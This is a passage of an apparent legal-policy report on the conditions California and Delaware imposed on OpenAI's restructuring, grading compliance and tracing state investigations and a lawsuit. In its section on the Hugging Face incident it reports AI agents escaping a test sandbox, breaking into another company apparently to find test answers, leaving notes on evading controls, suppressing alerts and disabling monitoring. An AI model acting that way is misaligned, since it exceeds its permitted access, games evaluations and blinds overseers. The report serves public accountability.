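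The charity claims would also depend on how the Foundation responded. If it sued the company at once and replaced the directors who had approved the release, neither attorney general would have much to complain about. If it did nothing, its directors would have to explain why they let the company overrule their safety committee. Jennings would then have a strong case, because she could rely on the committee's judgment that the model was dangerous and would not need to prove it herself.

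Bonta could sue OpenAI Group under unfair-competition law if, for example, the company had told customers that it would not release a model without the committee's approval. This would be the state's most direct option, but he would have to show more than a broken promise to the Foundation.

A judge can issue a temporary order within days, long before a trial. But the attorneys general would first have to know about the dispute, and OpenAI has no express duty to tell them that the committee has objected.

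If the committee never objected to a release, which is the more likely failure, the attorneys general would find it much harder to act. They would have to subpoena records and use them to prove that the committee's members should have stopped the release and failed to do so out of disloyalty or bad faith.

### The officeholder's choice

All of the states' options depend on an elected official deciding to sue. A court will not normally order an attorney general to bring a case, and nobody can appeal a decision not to sue. An attorney general may also hesitate because OpenAI employs thousands of people in California, and because a defeat could establish that the state had less authority than people had assumed.

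A future attorney general could agree with the Foundation to end the memorandum without asking a judge or announcing it. An agreed court judgment would have been harder to abandon, because they would have had to go back to the judge.

Bonta and Jennings, who negotiated the conditions, will still be in charge of enforcing them from January 2027, when they begin new terms that run until January 2031. Bonta won re-election on 3 November 2026 (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). Jennings won the Democratic nomination in September (Bouthier, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, 2026), and Democrats then kept every statewide office in Delaware, including hers (Byrne, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*, 2026). California's term limits prevent Bonta from seeking another term.

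Having two offices provides some protection if one loses interest, since neither can waive the other's rights. But Delaware is less able to substitute for California than the reverse, because California has the contract and a much larger staff. Delaware has about a million people, and its Department of Justice also prosecutes the state's crimes. Either office would also have to pay for its own lawsuit over safety, at least until it won.

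Federal action could also limit enforcement. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and neither the memorandum nor the general law of charities is an AI law. But Congress could pass a statute barring states from regulating AI development, which could give OpenAI a defence against some of the claims in the table.

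The memorandum might survive such a statute better than the state's other powers. In American Airlines v. Wolens (1995), the US Supreme Court considered a federal law that stopped states from regulating airlines' prices and services. The court rejected the passengers' claims under a state consumer-fraud statute but allowed them to sue for breach of contract, because the airline had chosen to make the promises. Bonta could argue that OpenAI likewise chose to make its commitments. OpenAI would reply that a state official had demanded them in exchange for not suing, so they were regulation in the form of a contract.

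## Did OpenAI keep its promises in the first year?

OpenAI kept most of the promises that outsiders can check. It stayed in California, left the Foundation with the power to appoint the company's directors, and added a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The annual public report may be an exception, because there was no sign of it in early November 2026, after the natural deadline. There is no public evidence either way for nearly half of the commitments.

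### Twenty grades

Not For Private Gain published the most detailed outside assessment in early September 2026. Its signatories were Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI, also an advocacy group. They called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". They relied on OpenAI's announcements, the transcript of Musk v. Altman and press reports.

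The group graded twenty commitments in the California Attorney General's memorandum, all except the one on experts. It rated five "compliant". It rated another eight "presumed compliant", which in practice meant that it knew of no breach but had little evidence of compliance. It called three "potentially noncompliant" and one "partially compliant", was uncertain about another, and left two open because their deadlines had not passed.

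The table starts with the commitments best supported by public evidence and ends with those in dispute or still open. It includes events after the review.

| Commitment (California paragraph) | Grade, September 2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California (1) | Compliant | Still in San Francisco |
| Foundation's power over directors (2) | Compliant | Foundation still holds the Class N stock |
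| Same mission for both organisations (3) | Compliant | No announced change since closing |
| Publishing the Charter (4) | Compliant | On OpenAI's website |
| Committee's power to halt releases (11) | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| Second Foundation-only director (14) | To be determined | Appointed on 9 September |
| Foundation directors' duty to the mission (5) | Presumed compliant | No announced change |
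| Charitable assets in California (6) | Presumed compliant | None |
| Foundation's six vetoes (7) | Presumed compliant | No sign of an unapproved act |
| Committee's approval right (9) | Presumed compliant | Contract unpublished |
| Chair's access to company meetings (10) | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair; his attendance is unknown |
| Meetings with the attorneys general (18) | Presumed compliant | None |
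| 21-day notice (19) | Presumed compliant | No known event that required one |
| Training for directors on both boards (21) | Presumed compliant | None |
| Conflict policies and board committees (16) | Uncertain | No confirmation that the committees exist |
| Mission-only rule (8) | Potentially noncompliant | In the certificate; its use is in dispute |
| Reducing risks to teens and others (12) | Partially compliant | New protections, but also lawsuits |
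| Staff and resources for the Foundation (13) | Potentially noncompliant | Agreement unpublished; no known oversight staff |
| Majority of independent directors (15) | Potentially noncompliant | Depends on who counts |
| Annual public report (17) | To be determined | No sign of one in early November |

It is reasonable to assume that the Foundation has not skipped a 21-day notice for a sale, because OpenAI could hardly sell control of the company in secret. It is less safe to assume that the Safety and Security Committee has its approval right, because OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract that should contain it.

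A proposal by OpenAI could also reduce the Foundation's assets. In July 2026 the company reportedly suggested that AI companies each give the federal government 5 percent of their shares. It has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which might include the Foundation's. At the March 2026 valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI Group was worth about $43 billion. If all of those shares came from the Foundation, it would lose roughly a fifth of its stake, and the other investors would lose nothing.

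### Two directors out of eleven

In the summer of 2026, Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board. On 21 July, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added two directors to both boards: David Vélez, who founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation emphasised their experience of leading global institutions.

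Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board on 9 September met the condition for a second Foundation-only director seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

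OpenAI did more here than the memorandum required. Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee, and he can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote, a right that paragraph 10 gives only to the committee's chair. If the committee's other members have not changed since closing, two of its five members now serve only the charity, and the three who also sit on the company's board can outvote them.

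The appointment did not satisfy the advocates behind the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website marking the first anniversary of the deal in October 2026. They are probably the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since they say they sent Bonta a letter in May 2026, and the coalition sent him one that month asking him to revisit the deal. A press release on the Economic Security Project's website describes EyesOnOpenAI as a group of California civic organisations that want an independent charity to control OpenAI's nonprofit assets.

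The advocates concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for its board "but not the intent". They also wrote that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits under this structure, so they were judging the deal as much as the company's compliance with it. Their complaint that Christiano arrived at the last minute is unfair, because he arrived seven weeks before the deadline.

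But they are right about the overlap. The number of directors who sit on both boards rose from seven to nine, while the number who sit only on the Foundation's rose from one to two. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the nine shared directors to dismiss a company director.

Neither group objects that the word "current" in paragraph 14 may rule out a newcomer such as Christiano. An attorney general would gain little by insisting on that reading.

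### Who counts as independent?

A majority of OpenAI Group's nine directors must be independent. Altman is the only employee or manager among them. If he is also the only director who isn't independent, the board easily meets the requirement, with eight independent directors out of nine.

But outside interests can also disqualify a director, and Not For Private Gain lists business ties for five others:

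- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer.
- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince both run companies that buy OpenAI's products.

The other three directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, have no listed ties. OpenAI Group needs five independent directors, so at least two of the five with business ties must count as independent.

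OpenAI may have a reasonable case for counting Vélez and Vince as independent, since a bank can change its software supplier and its chief executive has little reason to want an unsafe model on the market. The case for Taylor is weaker because his company's products use OpenAI's models, so a delayed release could affect his business. If the two bankers count as independent but Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi do not, the board has exactly five independent directors.

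OpenAI has not disclosed which directors it counts as independent or how it decides, so an outsider can hardly reach a firmer conclusion than the coalition's grade of "potentially noncompliant." The coalition also found no public confirmation that OpenAI Group had set up the three committees that must consist entirely of independent directors.

The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and alleges "a pattern of self-dealing", based largely on evidence from *Musk v. Altman*. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo held shares. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum. The report also cites Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look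 into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

These holdings do not by themselves show that OpenAI broke a condition. Paragraph 16 requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and Delaware law generally permits a deal in which a director has a stake if informed directors with no stake in it approve it in good faith. It would therefore help to know whether Altman and D'Angelo recused themselves when the company considered the Cerebras contract. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict policy.

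### The annual report

The promise of a "fully public" annual report should be the easiest to check. The natural deadline for the first report was 28 October 2026. In early November, the OpenAI Foundation's ten latest news items went back to before the July appointments and did not include the report. A few days later, the newest items in OpenAI's own newsroom were product launches.

This does not prove that OpenAI missed the deadline. The company may not accept that the report was due by then, and could have published it later in the year. The memorandum also does not specify where OpenAI Group must publish the report, so it could have appeared somewhere less prominent. But a report meant to inform the public is not much use if people cannot easily find it.

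Without the report, there is no official account of what the Safety and Security Committee did in its first year. Kolter testified in May, before the Hugging Face incident and the release of Astra. A few weeks' delay would hardly justify a lawsuit, but investors and the public would lack that account while OpenAI prepares to sell shares.

### Staff for grants but not for oversight

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Robert Kaiden became chief financial officer and Jeff Arnold became director of operations. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to the Foundation to lead its AI resilience grants, and Jacob Trefethen took charge of its life sciences grants.

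The OpenAI Foundation also announced in March that it was looking for an executive director. Inside Philanthropy called this "the most important hire OpenAI hasn't made" and found the post still empty in mid-2026. It remained empty when Not For Private Gain published its review in September, and the Foundation's news list showed no appointment in early November. No condition requires a chief executive, but without one the Foundation depends heavily on its part-time directors.

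In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. Those it named included heads of Alzheimer's work, grant operations and talent. It mentioned many others "across our programs and operations", but none overseeing OpenAI Group's safety decisions.

The coalition graded the commitment on staff and resources "potentially noncompliant" for this reason, but it may be blaming the wrong organisation. If the Foundation has never asked OpenAI Group for people to support the committee, the company has not broken its promise under paragraph 13, and the Foundation's directors are at fault for not asking. The *OpenAI Report Card* is wrong to claim that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, because no paragraph contains that requirement.

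Taylor's description of the nonprofit at the Musk trial as a "grantmaking organization" fits this pattern of hiring. Not For Private Gain said it showed a "concerning divergence" between OpenAI's commitments and how its leaders viewed the nonprofit. But when Christiano joined in September, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI", and Taylor said that Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight. These statements are much closer to the memorandum, though by then the Hugging Face incident had made the committee's role hard to ignore.

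### Disputes about safety

OpenAI has kept the literal promise in paragraph 8, because the mission-only rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate. The coalition doubts that the company follows the rule, mainly because of how it ran its tests before the Hugging Face incident. But the rule limits what OpenAI Group's directors and the committee's members may consider, and employees made the decisions the coalition describes. Proving a breach would require evidence that directors knew of the danger and gave weight to commercial interests, and the coalition cites none.

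The coalition's "partially compliant" grade on teenagers seems too harsh. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The coalition cites Florida's lawsuit and child-safety experts who think OpenAI's protections are inadequate. The protections may well be inadequate, but paragraph 12 sets no standard for them.

The two sets of critics judge OpenAI's handling of its mission differently. The *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI removed safety from the mission, citing Gioino's (2026) report that the mission statement lost its safety language when the company restructured. The coalition graded the mission commitment "compliant". Both can be right, because paragraph 3 preserves only the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation at closing, not other versions that OpenAI had used. The shorter mission statement had been in OpenAI's Charter since 2018.

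The advocates have less support for their claim that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, the year before it. The advocates also say the Preparedness team ended just before the Hugging Face incident, but it ended the month after.

The coalition has a stronger complaint about OpenAI's written safety policies, although no condition requires the company to keep them up to date. OpenAI had promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. By early September 2026, it had not updated the document since April 2025, so the framework did not mention that OpenAI was now two organisations or that the committee could halt a release even if the framework's thresholds allowed it. Employees who relied on the document would have had outdated information about who could stop a release.

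In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Under SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks that framework. But the coalition found it weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain areas, and it mostly covers released models. In August, OpenAI announced that it would update the Preparedness Framework.

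### What OpenAI could publish

OpenAI could settle several of these disputes by publishing a few documents. The approval contract would show what the committee can block. The Support and Services Agreement and figures on the staff provided under it would show whether the Foundation has asked for help and received it. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some test results and security measures secret, but those reasons do not apply to the names of its independent directors.

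The attorneys general know more than the public, but the California memorandum does not require Bonta to publish a record of his office's meetings with OpenAI or announce whether he thinks the company has complied. If OpenAI broke one of its private commitments, the public might not find out unless he sued.

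## What did the attorneys general do after the Hugging Face incident?

California and Delaware both subpoenaed OpenAI, and California sued the company on 16 November 2026. But Alabama, which has no agreement with OpenAI, announced a subpoena more than five weeks before California did. The incident was the first hard test of the conditions, and there is no public sign that they gave either state an early warning.

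### An attack that OpenAI did not notice

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were running AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without human help. These agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

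The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the complaint the California Attorney General later filed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own models were responsible, and disclosed this on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed or dismissed several warnings. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack there were signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 others cited press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring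 of the tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time.

OpenAI had not noticed the attack, so it could not have told the attorneys general about it. No condition expressly required it to tell them about the notes and the emails, though it could have done so.

KQED reports that California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear whether these included Bonta and Jennings.

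### The committee's part

The Safety and Security Committee had the best chance of preventing the incident from inside the organisation. There is no public evidence that it reviewed the July tests beforehand or that anyone passed the two employees' warnings on to it. Its known interventions concerned releases. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said in November 2025 that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed his committee's position, so the committee may have carried on as before.

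The committee appeared in OpenAI's public account only after the attack. On 24 July a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). Involving the committee was sensible, but it was not an outside check. It was already responsible for overseeing the safety of OpenAI's model development, so a thorough review would have had to examine whether the committee itself had missed something.

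In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promised changes in containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents that arise while it trains models.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models and took part in the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the committee and two other OpenAI bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied being the source of a press leak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini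 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The dispute seems mainly about how staff may work with outside groups, and the letter does not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for reporting a danger. The dispute still matters to the attorneys general because frightened employees are less likely to approach a state official.

### Fifteen states write to Altman

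The states first responded officially on 3 August, when 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to Altman. Neither Bonta nor Jennings signed. Politics may explain this better than the conditions do, since all 15 signatories were Republicans and Bonta and Jennings are Democrats.

The 15 made three requests. They wanted OpenAI to:

- preserve 11 categories of records, including material on earlier intrusions and on staff complaints about testing;
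- protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity;
- stop all internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

OpenAI did not have to comply with the letter, but the request to preserve records had some force because a court can penalise a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The request to stop testing was the boldest and most debatable. A developer that never tests whether its models can hack will not know how dangerous they are, so a long halt could have made later releases riskier. The attorneys general allowed for this by asking for a halt only until OpenAI could run the tests safely.

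Bird complained that OpenAI had "downplayed the severity of this breach", according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later in August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The letter may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own, including a planned stock-market listing.

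### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama went further than the other 14. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena dated 20 August and announced it four days later. He was investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). He did not need to show that OpenAI was a charity, had assets in Alabama or had promised the state anything.

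*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, from Alabama Attorney General Marshall's office, made 16 broad requests and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer. The office demanded much of what the conditions leave out, as the table shows.

| What Alabama demanded | Do the conditions require OpenAI to provide it? |
|---|---|
| All documents on the July intrusion and the tests that led to it | No |
| Documents on any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models | No |
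| Names of staff who had raised concerns about the safety of testing | No |
| Policies and procedures for testing models safely | Perhaps, as information about operations before a scheduled meeting |
| Proof of the damage to other people | No |
| New documents that come to light after the first answer | No |
| A sworn statement that the answers are complete | No |

The sworn statement is especially useful because it gives at least one employee a personal reason to be careful. Whoever signs it must declare that OpenAI has searched diligently and concealed nothing.

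A company can object that a request for "all documents" is excessive, and the two sides usually negotiate over what it must hand over. If OpenAI refused, Marshall could ask a court to step in. OpenAI, which is based in California, might then dispute whether an Alabama court could compel it, an argument Bonta would not face.

### California and Delaware follow

Politico reported California's investigation on 4 September. Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and other incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations. The office was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law.

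*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) made Delaware's subpoena public on 2 November. It is unclear whether Jennings's office cited the conditions as a reason for investigating. She did not need the conditions to issue the subpoena, because she already had a general power to investigate.

The table counts the days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after disclosure | Did the state have an agreement or conditions? |
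|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 states write to Altman | 13 | No |
| 24 August | Alabama announces its subpoena | 34 | No |
| 4 September | Politico reports California's investigation | 45 | Yes |
| 1 October | California announces its subpoena | 72 | Yes |
| 2 November | Spotlight Delaware reports Delaware's subpoena | 104 | Yes |
| 16 November | California sues | 118 | Yes |

The order of events does not prove that Bonta and Jennings were slow, because they could ask OpenAI questions informally before turning to subpoenas. Marshall had no such arrangement. An office may also act without announcing it. Bonta's complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so his office had served at least one besides the subpoena of 30 September.

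Other authorities were pursuing OpenAI at the same time. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed the company in a consumer-protection inquiry. On 14 October eight states sued it separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Six of the eight had signed the August letter, but the lawsuits concern ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and bad advice to adults, not the July attack.

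### What California alleges

Bonta's lawsuit appears to be the first by any state over the incident, according to a BBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court, which would also hear a dispute over the memorandum, but he did not sue for breach of contract. The caption cites only the state's unfair-competition law and the Civil Code section on public nuisances, and Bonta does not mention the memorandum in the opening paragraphs, where he sets out his case.

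He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. Attributing the attack to careless testing helps his case legally, since it is easier to hold a company responsible for that than for a machine's unpredictable behavior.

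The unfair-competition claim rests partly on alleged deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. If the assurances were false, he can make this claim without proving that OpenAI owed California any special duty.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with the rights or safety of a considerable number of people, such as river pollution. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who uses an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. OpenAI can reply that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, which can sue for themselves. Much will depend on whether the judge regards the July attack as a past event or as evidence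 of a continuing danger.

Bonta's evidence for a continuing danger includes later discoveries. He alleges similar attacks on code databases, informational websites, and foreign government databases holding health information. He also describes an incident in which a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

### Why Bonta left the memorandum out

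The memorandum would have been a poor basis for this lawsuit. It binds only the Foundation, which did not run the tests, and no paragraph clearly forbids what happened in July. The closest provision is the loose promise about risks to "teens and others". That covers Hugging Face, but OpenAI could point to many measures it had taken.

The emails that the New York Times described are the best public evidence for a claim under the mission-only rule, since executives apparently responded to a safety concern by citing a release date. But the rule applies to directors' decisions, and Altman is the only executive on the board. The published account does not identify the executives who replied.

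Bonta may use the memorandum later. California courts let a plaintiff base an unfair-competition claim on a broken contract if the conduct was also unlawful, unfair or deceptive. He also has years left to bring a claim under charity law, and documents from this lawsuit could help him decide whether to do so.

He named the Foundation as a defendant even without a contract claim. This could matter because a judge's order against both organisations would bind both the company and the charity that appoints its directors. He did not need the memorandum to name the Foundation. Alabama's subpoena defines OpenAI to include the Foundation, and four nonprofits named it in their own unfair-competition lawsuit on 12 November.

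### What California wants from the court

The relief listed in the caption is abatement (an order to remove a nuisance), an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), civil penalties and other equitable relief. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops models and give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

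EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation. The total depends on how violations are counted. If each of about 80 incidents is a violation, the penalty would be $200,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack is one, it would be $1.75 million. Both sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size. But in deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled or the number of misleading statements that reached them. If that method produced a million violations, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

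The injunction could change OpenAI's behaviour more than the money would. A judge could, for instance, require secure test environments, live human monitoring or prompt reports of escapes, none of which the conditions require. If Bonta won these requirements in court or in a settlement, an ordinary consumer lawsuit would have given California some of the most important protections it did not obtain in October 2025.

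### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta writes that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta does not define a loss of control or divide the incidents by seriousness in the passage where he gives the number, so an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that broke into another company. Some of the incidents may also have happened after July. But the figure came from OpenAI rather than from a critic, and Boone does not report that OpenAI disputed it.

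The word "recently" also suggests that Bonta's office learned the total through the investigation. OpenAI had been required to meet with his office quarterly since October 2025. If staff had reported these incidents at the meetings as they happened, Bonta probably wouldn't have described the total as a recent admission.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed that investigation. He writes that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This allegation is the most relevant to the conditions because paragraph 18 of the memorandum assumes that OpenAI will keep the attorney general informed about its operations. If Bonta is right, the company withheld information even when he had the legal power to demand it.

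He could have just asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas. By suing, he also gains discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence and have its witnesses answer questions under oath. A lawsuit takes longer, but OpenAI would find it harder to limit its answers to documents it had chosen.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He added that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

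The objection about being singled out has some merit. Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which also named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants over loss-of-control incidents. One of the nonprofits' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, helped write Not For Private Gain's assessments of the restructuring. But OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, and the fact that the danger is widespread does not excuse careless testing.

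Pusateri's claim that OpenAI engaged constructively contradicts Bonta's claim that it stonewalled, but both could be partly true. OpenAI may have held many meetings and answered many questions while refusing to hand over its internal records of the incidents. Its lawyers might have had ordinary reasons to resist, such as protecting security details or communications with lawyers. The judge can settle much of this by comparing what Bonta requested with what he received.

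California gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal response was not due before mid-December. Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosures about some problems have also become evidence against it. Boone notes that Bonta cited the company's own report that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that sees its published research quoted in a lawsuit may publish less, and the conditions don't counter that incentive.

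### Did having an agreement help?

Alabama, which had set no conditions on OpenAI, issued a subpoena under its existing powers, and so did California and Delaware. California based its lawsuit on statutes that apply to any business. It was the first to sue because OpenAI has its headquarters there, Bonta has a large staff of consumer lawyers, and the state's unfair-competition law is among the broadest in the country, not because of the agreement.

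The conditions, and the long review that produced them, may have given the two offices some smaller advantages, including familiarity with the company. Alabama's subpoena lists "OpenAI Foundation" and "OpenAI, Inc." as separate organisations, although the first is the new name of the second. It covers OpenAI Group only through a general reference to affiliates. Bonta's office, which had negotiated the new structure, named both organisations correctly. This familiarity saves time, although Marshall could have found the correct names on OpenAI's website.

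Scheduled meetings may also have let the two offices question OpenAI within days of the attack, but nobody has said publicly whether they did. If they did, the conversations evidently did not satisfy either office, since both later used subpoenas.

The conditions may be most valuable as a standard of conduct. Like Alabama, California and Delaware can ask whether OpenAI deceived consumers, but they can also use subpoenaed emails and minutes to examine whether the committee and the directors put the mission first. If those records show that directors knew of the danger and let testing continue to meet a release date, the mission-only rule would make their decision much harder to defend.

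Despite these possible benefits, many things did not reach the public through the conditions. Hugging Face revealed the attack, and journalists revealed the employees' warnings and the agents' notes. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to report an intrusion into the country's health-care system, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A quarterly meeting with each attorney general was very probably due during those 84 days, though OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion for that whole period.

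The two offices might have learned some of this privately. But Bonta is unlikely to have learned all of it, since he is suing partly because OpenAI would not give him the information. When the restructuring closed, the California Department of Justice announced that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", but in the lawsuit thirteen months later he accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting growth ahead of safety.

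A duty to report incidents would not by itself have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. But if OpenAI's staff had recognised the earlier escapes, a reporting duty could have exposed those escapes and given the attorneys general a reason to ask about the test environment before agents used it to reach Hugging Face.

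## Do the conditions amount to a standing monitorship?

The conditions do not amount to a monitorship in the usual sense. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can supervise OpenAI for as long as the conditions last, but no independent person has the job of checking whether the company keeps its safety promises. North Carolina's attorney general secured an independent monitor when a hospital chain bought a charity's hospitals in 2019, though that deal also shows that a monitor can do little when the company is slow to cooperate.

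### What a monitor is

Federal prosecutors in the United States have detailed rules on corporate monitors because they often settle criminal cases against companies without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but drop it later if the company meets the agreement's terms, while in a non-prosecution agreement they file no charge. Either agreement can require the company to accept a monitor, often a lawyer or a specialist firm, who checks whether it is complying.

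The basic rules are nine principles for choosing and using monitors, which Craig Morford, then the acting deputy attorney general, issued after a controversy over a monitor's fee. A company had agreed to pay John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general, between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months as its monitor, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical* (2008).

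*Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008) defined a monitor as an outsider who works for neither the company nor the government. The monitor's main task is to assess whether the company is following the terms meant to stop it from repeating its misconduct. The company remains responsible for designing its own safeguards and can reject the monitor's advice. But the rejection and the reasons for it must be reported to the government, which may count the rejection against the company.

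The Justice Department has since become more reluctant to appoint monitors. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) told prosecutors to consider first whether a regulator could do the job. If they still want a monitor, the agreement must state the monitor's responsibilities, the length of the term and a cap on hourly rates. The monitor submits a work plan and a budget, and meets with the company and the government together at least twice a year.

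These rules bind only federal prosecutors, so state attorneys general can design a monitorship as they like. The U.S. Department of Justice's guidance on civil settlements uses a looser definition, which covers any third party whose job is to monitor the other side's compliance, whatever the agreement calls that person. The California memorandum could therefore create a monitorship without using the word.

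The federal rules suggest six tests:

- independence from both the company and the government;
- a written mandate and a work plan;
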